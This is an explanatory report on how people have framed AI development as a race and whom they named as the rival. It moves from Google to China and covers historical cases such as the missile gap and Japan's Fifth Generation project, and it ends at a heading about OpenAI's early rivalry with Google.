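# Who the AI race is said to be against: how the named rival has changed, and with what effects

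## What does it mean to say that AI is a race against someone?

Race framing means describing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between named parties, one of which will win. Heads of technology companies, politicians, military officials and journalists all do it, but the named rival, the party they say they have to beat, has changed over the years. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator and soon to co-found the AI company OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was "leading China, and all others".

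Altman had a company in mind and Trump had countries. The word "race" covers both, and a good deal of confusion follows from that.

### Companies, states and armies

Companies compete in markets, where several can do well at once. The most important competitors in AI are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general AI models. Their ranking changes often. Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* how Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and how OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, sees the development of AI tools as largely a market competition in which dozens of private firms pursue profit, and revenue and market share are the best measures of success.

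When states compete for technological leadership, the stakes are growth and influence over decades. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) cites the industrial revolution as the precedent. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per head, while Russia's rose by 7 percent. By 1900 Europe accounted for 62 percent of the world's manufacturing, and its military power had grown accordingly. These gains depended on how widely a country used machines, which is not quite the same as inventing them first.

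An arms race in the strict sense is narrower, covering only states that build up their military forces in response to each other. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* adopts the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of two or more nations. The nations must be roughly comparable in strength, and their rivalry, not a domestic cause, must drive the growth. Defence budgets historically grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, sometimes by 20 or 25. The Anglo-German naval race before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the Cold War are the textbook cases.

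Military AI fell far short of that in 2020. Bloomberg Government put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion, about 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent. He saw armed forces as competing to adopt the technology well rather than to outspend each other.

Those figures are now out of date. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion, including $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics". That is about 3.6 percent of the total, but the comparison with 2020 is loose because a good part of the money would pay for aircraft and supply lines. According to Breaking Defense (2026), most of the drone money depended on a separate budget bill. Wallace measured military spending as a whole,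 so the total matters more for Wallace's purposes than the AI share. A budget of $1.5 trillion would be roughly twice that of 2020, an average rise of some 11 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. There is therefore more evidence for an arms race today than in 2021, but anyone claiming that one exists would still have to show that China's spending is also growing abnormally and that each side is reacting to the other.

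States can also make each other less safe without meeting Wallace's test. In the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis described in 1978, steps that one state takes for its own safety reduce the safety of others, who then respond in kind. Germany's interest in chemical weapons in the First World War arose partly from fear of French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered from these weapons, and neither army gained much. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* treats the security dilemma as the better description of military AI, with speed as the main worry. If one army lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its opponents will feel pressure to do the same.

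### AGI and the finish line

Many people who speak of an AI race expect it to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as people. That would be a more dramatic outcome than a gain in market share or a bigger navy. A single such system could keep a firm's accounts, write its software and plan its experiments. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which AI must match the most competent humans in every field.

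It matters how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. If those writers are right, AGI has not led to any country ruling the others, so AGI alone cannot be what makes the contest a race. Most advocates of racing rely on a further idea, decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". An AI that could find and destroy all of an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers might give a country this advantage, because the enemy's nuclear weapons would no longer deter anyone. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that this would work, because countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

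Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include decisive strategic advantage in their definition of a race to AGI. They point out that a race has a clearly defined end, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race.

### How to check a race claim

Someone who says that AI is a race makes four claims, each of which can be true or false regardless of the others: that there are competitors, that there is a prize, that some competitors are ahead of others, and that losing would have bad consequences.

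Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw a similar list from the case for racing. Its proponents assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who that is, and that some other actor is racing or soon will be. These assumptions cover who is racing, what the winner gains and what the losers risk. They barely cover how far ahead or behind each competitor is, although politicians and executives often base their arguments on that. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, told the US Senate in 2018 that with tighter rules "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

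Two well-known claims that AI is a race differ in what the winner would gain. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by saying that "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. Those opening lines name no competitor besides the United States and don't say where the race ends. The gains they describe come in degrees, since a country can set some standards and not others. A year earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had written that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage", that China could still compete, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. Proof that no AI could disarm a nuclear power would badly damage Aschenbrenner's claim and leave the White House's more or less intact.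 News that American firms were losing foreign customers to cheap Chinese models would do roughly the opposite.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge points out that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he adds that the existing race to AGI is mostly between US companies. Two countries may also compete hard while pursuing different goals. As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

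Speakers differ most over what the winner gets. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) quotes that line to dispute the thinking behind it. For David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, winning meant that the world runs on American technology. Arbel and Tokson deny that there is a finish line. They argue that AI, unlike the space race with its flag on the Moon, is an ongoing competition in which leads are temporary. They allow one possible exception, an AI that improves itself so fast that its owner's lead compounds, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down. Their case against a finish line depends on that expectation.

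The gap between competitors in AI is hard to measure. In older arms races, an analyst could count battleships or missiles, but Lewis writes in the CEPA article that AI has so many statistics that an artful selection can support any story. The leader's own progress may also narrow the gap. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1.

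The harm from losing, a separate variable in formal models of races, depends largely on what the winner gains. If the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, the loser may never recover. If not, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, the other nations can at least resist domination together and may eventually catch up. In that case, Arbel and Tokson would treat a lead in AI like a lead in any other globally competitive industry, as worth having but not worth unlimited sacrifice.

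### Counting race talk

People can talk about an AI race even if nobody is racing. Such talk is easier to measure than an actual race, and it may have effects of its own. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) therefore assesses the risks of both the narrative and an actual race.

Researchers at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, attempted it in a study called *Mainframes*. They searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in the news agency Reuters, the US defence publication Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They looked for a "competition frame", by which they meant any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, military or otherwise. "Arms race" counted, and so did "battle for talent", "two-man contest" and "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that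 alarmed Americans in 1957. (The Sputnik comparison returned in January 2025 with DeepSeek's model, as Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, describe.)

The researchers then sorted the uses by purpose: some speakers wanted to motivate a change in the status quo, some to explain the state of the world, and some to criticise the frame itself. Two examples from outside their sample show motivation and critique. In a debate in late 2019, the presidential candidate Andrew Yang warned that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now". *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) quoted Yang and argued for a mix of competition and cooperation.

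The number of articles that used the frame kept growing, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015 because coverage of AI as a whole then grew faster. Explanation was the most common purpose, while motivation and critique became more common. In the United States, the people who most often used the frame to motivate came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, the French and Russian governments used it this way most often. This doesn't show that Chinese officials avoided such language, since a search of English articles would miss most of what they tell Chinese newspapers.

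The sample covers only three outlets, two of which serve readers with a professional interest in defence or foreign policy. The data also end in 2019, before ChatGPT and before the US restricted chip exports to China. It is hard to tell from the counts who the rival was, because the definition includes both companies and governments. A higher count may mean more talk about Google or more talk about China.

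*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) widened the search to 325 US news sources and added 2020. The share again peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled out. Of 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, little more than 1 percent used the competition frame, and Google appeared in those articles more often than any other organisation. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, was the largest single source, with 380 of 1,702 uses, so the totals may not reflect the opinion of journalists. The method was also crude. The researchers searched for words such as "battle" or "competition" within 20 characters of "AI", which could also catch articles about a students' AI competition.

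For later years, Stone (2024) examined 300,000 words from politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, the UK and the US in *International AI Narratives Research*. Industry speakers very consistently framed AI as a race, while campaigners and academics switched between many frames.

The table below names the rivals the speakers wanted to beat, which frequency counts do not show. Two entries have no rival: the 2018 charter in which OpenAI warned against a "competitive race", and *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a comment in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review published after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington.

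| Date | Speaker | Named rival | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Sam Altman, to Elon Musk | Google | Altman's email |
| 2017 | Sam Altman, to US intelligence officials | China | Transformer |
| 2018 | OpenAI, in its charter | None | OpenAI |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the US Senate | Chinese technology companies | Transformer |
| 2021 | US National Security Commission on AI | China | Transformer |
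| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | China's Communist Party | Transformer |
| 2024 | Opponents of a California AI safety bill | China, with the bill as its helper | Transformer |
| January 2025 | Senator Chuck Schumer | China, after DeepSeek's release | Liu and Widder |
| July 2025 | White House, in the AI Action Plan | China | Arbel and Tokson |
| 2026 | Doug Kelly, of the Meta-funded American Edge Project | Domestic critics, whom Kelly linked to Chinese propaganda | Transformer |
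| 2026 | Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, of the Carnegie Endowment | AI itself | Transformer |
| September 2026 | Donald Trump | "China, and all others" | Rendall and colleagues |
| September 2026 | Beijing Review | None | Beijing Review |

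## What happened in earlier technology races when the rival changed or proved weaker than claimed?

The United States named rivals in technology long before AI. For the atomic bomb, the intercontinental missile and the computers of the 1980s, there is now enough evidence to compare what Americans believed about the rival with what the rival was doing.

### The atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the German government started a uranium programme the next spring. Leading physicists warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be two years ahead (Quinn, 2014, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). That warning gave urgency to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, which had priority for scarce materials and labour. At times it used more top-priority ratings than all other Army and non-Army programmes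 combined, according to *“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995).

German planners had lost faith in a bomb by the end of 1942. Their research went on, but they never built an industrial programme like the American one, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Americans didn't know this. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team of scientists and soldiers called the Alsos Mission into Europe behind the advancing armies, and sometimes ahead of them, to investigate the German programme. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the team captured documents in Strasbourg. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one in any reasonable time.

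One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, asked to leave the Los Alamos laboratory in late 1944, when it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he sailed home on Christmas Eve. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his 1985 memoir, he wrote that his only reason for being there was to stop Hitler from having the bomb alone. He had already been shocked that March, when Groves remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and were losing thousands of soldiers a day. After he asked to leave, security officers produced a thick dossier accusing him of spying. They had to concede that it was worthless, but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving.

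Rotblat also asked why others who had joined out of fear of Germany stayed. The most common reason they gave was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He added that all of these scientists were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. This account rests only on Rotblat's memory after forty years, and he admitted that he could not vouch for Groves's exact words.

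The planners had looked beyond Germany much earlier. On 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, the small group that oversaw the project, discussed where to use the first bomb and favoured a Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, in the Pacific. According to the minutes, the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from the bomb if it failed to go off, so the committee's respect for German science counted against using it on Germany. Makhijani calls the discussion a blue-sky exercise, since nobody knew when a bomb would exist or where the fleet would be. But he found no plans for using it on Germany, and the Army chose to carry it on the B-29, an aircraft never meant for the European theatre. The scientists and the people directing them had been working against different enemies for some two years, and Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was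 amazed when Makhijani showed him the minutes.

The evidence on the Soviet Union is more mixed. Groves told the television producer Fred Freed in 1963 that almost from the start he had wanted to protect the secrets from Russia as well as from Germany and Japan. His reasons were that the work belonged to the American taxpayer and that the bomb should come as a complete surprise. This is a much weaker claim than that the bomb was meant for the Soviets. But his officers acted on the concern. Shortly after the fighting in Europe ended, Alsos entered a German town the night before Soviet troops were due and removed an appreciable share of the world's radium. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that in 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised on using the bomb, presumed that Russia would be the next country able to build one.

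The news from Strasbourg did not change the programme. Makhijani attributes this to momentum, and quotes a letter of March 1945 in which James Byrnes, head of war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt of "relentless investigation and criticism" if the project failed. Groves found nothing puzzling about continuing, because the country was still at war and losing about 250 men a day in the Pacific, and he had orders to end the war sooner. Both explanations can be true, and neither depends on a threat from Germany. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says the aim gradually changed from deterring Germany to building a weapon for striking first. On this reading, the scientists who later opposed using the bomb still held their original view of its purpose.

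### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. Many Americans came to believe that there was a "missile gap" and that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviets might soon have three times as many. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting of mass production, and in June of that year a CIA paper treated the boast as fact.

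In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of essays and declassified documents, Bird and Bird compare the forecasts with the actual numbers. The forecasts in the table come from a joint estimate that the US intelligence agencies completed in February 1960, though the Air Force partly dissented. Analysts worked out the actual numbers later in the 1960s.

| Date | Actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
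|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. There had been signs that it was wrong. A panel of experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 test flights by the summer of 1959 but counted 25, which suggested an orderly programme rather than a crash effort. CIA analysts asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles and calculated that a force of 500 would need up to half a million construction workers, but there was no trace of such a workforce. In April 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. Air Force officers replied, correctly, that American spy planes had not yet covered most of the country, which made their forecast very hard to refute.

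Photographs refuted the claim of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. From August 1960 the Corona satellites covered far more Soviet territory than the U-2 spy planes had, and in 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The September 1961 intelligence estimate, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the number of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented again and estimated about 50. For mid-1963 the intelligence agencies now predicted 75 to 125, which turned out to be right, while the Air Force predicted 250.

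The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, had the most to gain from a high estimate of Soviet missiles, and Bird and Bird say the worst exaggerations came from the service likely to benefit. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same budget, so a low estimate suited them. They gave the lowest forecasts, 50 Soviet launchers for mid-1961 against the CIA's 150 and the Air Force's 200, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Their forecasts were also the closest to the truth, perhaps partly because of that interest.

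Politicians gained as well. Senators Stuart Symington, Henry Jackson, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy took up the Air Force's case against President Eisenhower, and Kennedy won the presidency in 1960. The history blog Weapons and Warfare probably overstates what Eisenhower knew when it says that he could tell from U-2 photographs and other intelligence that Khrushchev was lying, but would not reveal his sources. Bird and Bird write that the U-2 never settled how many missiles the Soviets had deployed, and the CIA's own forecasts were far too high. Until the Berlin crisis of 1961, Khrushchev gained too, because the bluff made his country look stronger than it was.

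The Soviet threat was real. The September 1961 estimate confirmed some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. Only intercontinental missiles, which could hit American cities from Soviet soil, were scarce, and the United States led in those by 1961 and probably by 1959.

The United States kept building missiles even after the missile gap proved false. The scare had helped to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, and the ICBM force grew until 1967, when it levelled off at 1,054. By then the Soviets were building fast, and around 1970 they overtook the United States in ICBMs. The ceilings in the 1972 arms-control agreement still reflected that lead. It is disputed whether the American build-up caused the Soviet one, but the order of events fits a security dilemma at least as well as it fits the original fear of a Soviet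 lead. Worry about Soviet missiles in the same period also led the United States to fund the Corona spy satellites, which provided the evidence that there was no gap.

### The Fifth Generation

Twenty years later the rival was Japan, an ally, and the contest was commercial. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) opened a research institute in Tokyo to build a "fifth generation" of computers over ten years. Its researchers, mostly young and on loan from the big electronics firms, wanted machines that would reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate languages. They planned to use logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine draws conclusions from them, and many processors working in parallel. They aimed for 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, thousands of times faster than machines of the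 time.

In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of wealth. They warned that Japan had a plan to dominate the industry that produced it and that the United States had none, and they wanted a national centre for the technology. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's rules of thumb. He had also co-founded companies that sold them, so he stood to gain if Washington took the warning seriously.

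The Japanese project produced working parallel machines, a programming language and an operating system, but little that customers wanted. Its special-purpose hardware had to compete with ordinary workstations that grew faster and cheaper every year. Andrew Pollack reported in the New York Times in June 1992 that the government had spent more than $400 million and was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The researchers had met some of their technical goals, but the forecast of Japanese dominance failed. That forecast had assumed that a well-organised plan would also be a correct one.

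By then the American response was mostly over. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched Strategic Computing, on which it spent about $1 billion over ten years. *Strategic Computing* (2002), by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, is a history of the programme. Robert Kahn, who designed much of it, wanted to connect work on chips, computer architecture and AI software so that advances in each would help the others. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had to persuade Congress to support the programme. The Japanese project was useful for this, as were three military applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

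The programme did not produce machine intelligence. The vehicle could follow a road under favourable conditions but was nowhere near useful in battle, and DARPA ended that work in the late 1980s. It shifted money towards high-performance computing, where parallel machines had made real progress. Roland and Shiman attribute the outcome mainly to problems inside the programme, where successive managers had different ideas and the software did not scale up. The failure in Tokyo had little to do with it. Competition from Japan had helped Cooper get the money but hardly affected how DARPA spent it.

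### Did the money do any good?

A government can spend money well even when it is wrong about a rival. The American chip consortium SEMATECH is a good test of spending against a rival because economists could compare firms inside and outside it. The rival in this case was strong, as Japan had overtaken the United States in world chip sales in the mid-1980s. In 1987, fourteen American chipmakers set up SEMATECH to improve manufacturing, with an annual budget of about $200 million, half of it from the federal government.

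Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow's *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996) considers two ways that Sematech, the American chip research consortium, might affect its members' spending. If firms invest too little in research that their competitors can copy, a consortium that commits them all to pay should raise total spending. If they are duplicating each other's work, sharing it should let them spend less. Irwin and Klenow compared members' research spending, relative to sales, with that of other American chip firms before and after 1987, and found that members cut their spending by about $300 million a year in total.

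That supports the second idea and weakens the case for the subsidy. If SEMATECH saved its members money, they had reason to pay for it themselves, and they did when federal funding ended in 1996. American firms had regained the lead in chip sales by then, which SEMATECH's supporters often cite. But a trade agreement with Japan, Korean competition in memory chips and Intel's success with microprocessors also helped American firms, and nobody has cleanly separated the effects.

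*Moonshot* (2023), by Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley, estimates how NASA contracts during the space race affected local economies. To separate the effect of the contracts from growth that would have happened anyway, Kantor and Whalley used declassified American intelligence reports to identify the technologies in which the Soviets were strong, then found the US counties and industries whose earlier patents resembled those technologies. These were well placed to win contracts once the race began, for reasons unrelated to how their economies were already doing. Manufacturing output and employment rose there relative to other places, but the gains were modest given the programme's reputation for spin-offs, about as large as one would expect from other kinds of government spending.

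NASA's budget also followed a different course from the missile programme's. It peaked in 1966 at over 4 percent of federal spending and had fallen to about 2 percent by 1970. Congress could tell when the goal of landing on the Moon had been met.

Defence research looks somewhat better in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen. They studied industries across rich countries, using changes in military research budgets because these tend to follow wars and political shifts more than the fortunes of particular industries. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 percent, companies' own research spending rose by 5 to 6 percent. This is the reverse of what happened at SEMATECH. The findings are compatible because SEMATECH pooled work that firms were already doing, while much military research pays for work that no firm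 would start alone.

*The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2023), by Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik, reviews research on government efforts to build up particular industries. It finds recent studies more favourable to these efforts than older ones, which mostly compared subsidised and unsubsidised industries without accounting for why governments had chosen the ones they subsidised. In one of its examples, South Korea launched a drive into steel, ships and chemicals in 1973 because it feared for its security after the United States had started to withdraw troops. Lane's research found that the targeted industries grew faster than the rest and kept their lead after the drive ended. Such a review can show that policy changes what a country makes, but it is harder to establish whether the change was worth its cost, and the answer differs from case to case.

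The findings of these studies hold whether or not the threat was real. Governments can fund good research in response to an overstated threat and bad research in response to an accurately described one. A false picture of the rival affects what they choose to buy. If the agencies had known in 1959 that the Soviets would have four launchers in 1961, student grants and satellites would have been just as good an investment, but the case for running a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once would have been much weaker.

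### Krugman's objection

The economist Paul Krugman attacked the idea of economic rivalry between nations in *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession* (Foreign Affairs, 1994). He argued that countries are not rivals in the way Coca-Cola and Pepsi are, where one's sale is usually the other's loss. Countries sell each other most of what they compete over and are each other's main customers, so Japanese growth also gives Americans better goods and a bigger market. He also argued that foreign competition did not explain the slower growth in American living standards. Comparing 1959–1973 with 1973–1990, he found that weaker productivity growth at home accounted for 91 percent of the slowdown in what an hour of American work could buy. He feared that talk of competitiveness would lead to wasted subsidies, trade wars and bad policy in areas unrelated to trade.

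Clyde Prestowitz, a former US trade negotiator, replied in the same journal that some trade is win-lose. When an airline orders from Airbus, Boeing loses the order and the well-paid jobs that come with it. In industries where costs fall steeply with experience, early sales can also decide who survives. This is a fair point about aircraft and chips, but it doesn't show that trade in general is win-lose, because a country can lose one such industry and still grow richer. Krugman had himself helped develop the theory that gave these exceptions academic credibility. Krugman's argument leaves out military power, though, and a country may reasonably care who makes its chips even if buying them abroad is cheaper.

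### How far the comparison with AI holds

News that the rival was weak did not stop any of the three programmes. By then, each had other reasons to continue: the war with Japan, a Soviet arsenal that was real but smaller than claimed, and DARPA's own plans for computing. These cases don't establish a general rule, since they are famous partly because the programmes were large and lasted. NASA's shrinking budget shows that governments sometimes spend less once a race is over.

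Private companies build and fund most AI. Groves had one employer, and the President could have stopped him, but today's frontier labs would still be competing with each other if every laboratory in China closed tomorrow. Like the Air Force in 1959, a company that warns of a foreign lead may profit from the policies it recommends. That is a reason to check the warning, though the Army and Navy's forecasts show that an interested party can be right. SEMATECH's record suggests also checking whether companies that receive public money in the name of a race would have done the same research anyway.

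Unlike missiles, AI models are sold to customers all over the world. As Krugman points out, if a Chinese firm offers a better or cheaper model, American developers lose sales but American users gain a tool. A rival's AI models can also be easier to inspect than its missiles. When DeepSeek's release set off talk of a new "Sputnik moment" in January 2025, anyone with suitable hardware could download the model and test it the same day, whereas the CIA had waited four years for its photographs. Outsiders still have to guess about models that companies keep private.

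## Whom did the AI labs first say they were racing?

OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google, and above all DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. They said so mostly in private. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left in 2018 and sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. The lawsuit made many of the founders' messages public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

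### "Someone other than Google"

Sam Altman began a May 2015 email to Musk by asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought "almost definitely not", so he wanted someone other than Google to get there first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. He gave no reason in the email for thinking AI couldn't be stopped, although the rest of his argument depends on it.

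Musk's motive was more personal. Fortune (2026) reports his testimony about a private conversation in 2015. By Musk's account, Google's co-founder Larry Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over the digital life of the future. Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because of that remark.

In public the founders named no rival. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and turn the discussion towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". But Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". His own contributions were about $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. On launch day in December 2015, Altman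 heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make the recruits huge counteroffers, and he proposed paying each recruit $100,000 to $200,000 more a year. The founding team got a rise of $100,000 the next day. Competition with Google was affecting OpenAI's budget and salaries before OpenAI had published any research.

The rival was often one man, DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The collected emails don't show what Hassabis had done to earn that description. Two years later Shivon Zilis, who worked with Musk, urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, according to court documents cited in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Musk doubted that he could. Hassabis also worried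 about OpenAI. In a January 2016 email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026), he warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger.

### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

In 2017 OpenAI's founders negotiated over making it a for-profit company because it needed far more money for computing. Musk wanted more than half the shares and control at the start, though he said his control would soon shrink as the board grew. On 20 September, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes after they wrote.

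Brockman and Sutskever had broadened an objection to Google into an objection to anyone having sole control of AGI. On that view, there is little reason to want OpenAI to win unless it is hard for one person to control.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. According to OpenAI, he put its chance of success at zero and planned to build a competitor inside Tesla, his car company. TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that Musk told employees there was no point in "the sheep" dictating safety if "the wolves" did not. The collected emails mention China as a competitor only once. In July 2017, Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's AI plans and predicted that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Altman mentioned China to US intelligence officials that year, but among themselves the founders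 kept comparing OpenAI with Google.

The trial in spring 2026 added sworn testimony but no ruling on the alleged betrayals. OpenAI's lawyer told jurors that Musk had cared about winning the AI race with Google and not about nonprofit status, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The emails are better evidence of the founders' motives than the testimony, because the founders wrote them at the time and not for a jury. In them, the founders express both a fear of concentrated power and a wish to hold it, and sometimes the same person expresses both.

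### How far ahead was Google?

The founders were right that Google had far greater resources. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, the company's other AI laboratory, had around 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. OpenAI had 600 GPUs and 55 employees. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Tesla, estimated that DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 were about $250 million, excluding computing. Brockman testified that OpenAI spent $30 million on computing in 2017. Google also led in research. It had 83 submissions to a major machine-learning conference in 2018, compared with 20 to 30 for each of the leading universities. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016, while OpenAI's best-known success was a program that played a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2.

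Sutskever was guessing at Google's figure in an email asking for more hardware, so he had a reason to guess high. But the gap was so wide that it would still have been large even if his guess was several times too high. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015.

The founders were less successful at predicting what the gap would mean. Musk wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant next to Google without "a dramatic change in execution and resources". OpenAI then set up a for-profit arm and raised $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, so his condition was at least partly met and the forecast can't simply be called wrong. In October 2020, Altman still wrote that OpenAI could not come close to matching DeepMind without many billions of dollars, although OpenAI had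 already released GPT-3, the most capable language model available to outside developers. Musk's stated rule was to always overestimate competitors, which may keep a company alert but leads to poor estimates.

Karpathy warned in January 2018 that competitors could copy any published advance almost at once, so OpenAI's open research might be helping Google for free. But OpenAI itself gained a great deal from Google's transformer. Although Google had more chips and staff, it didn't know which of its own ideas would matter most.

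### The promise to stop competing

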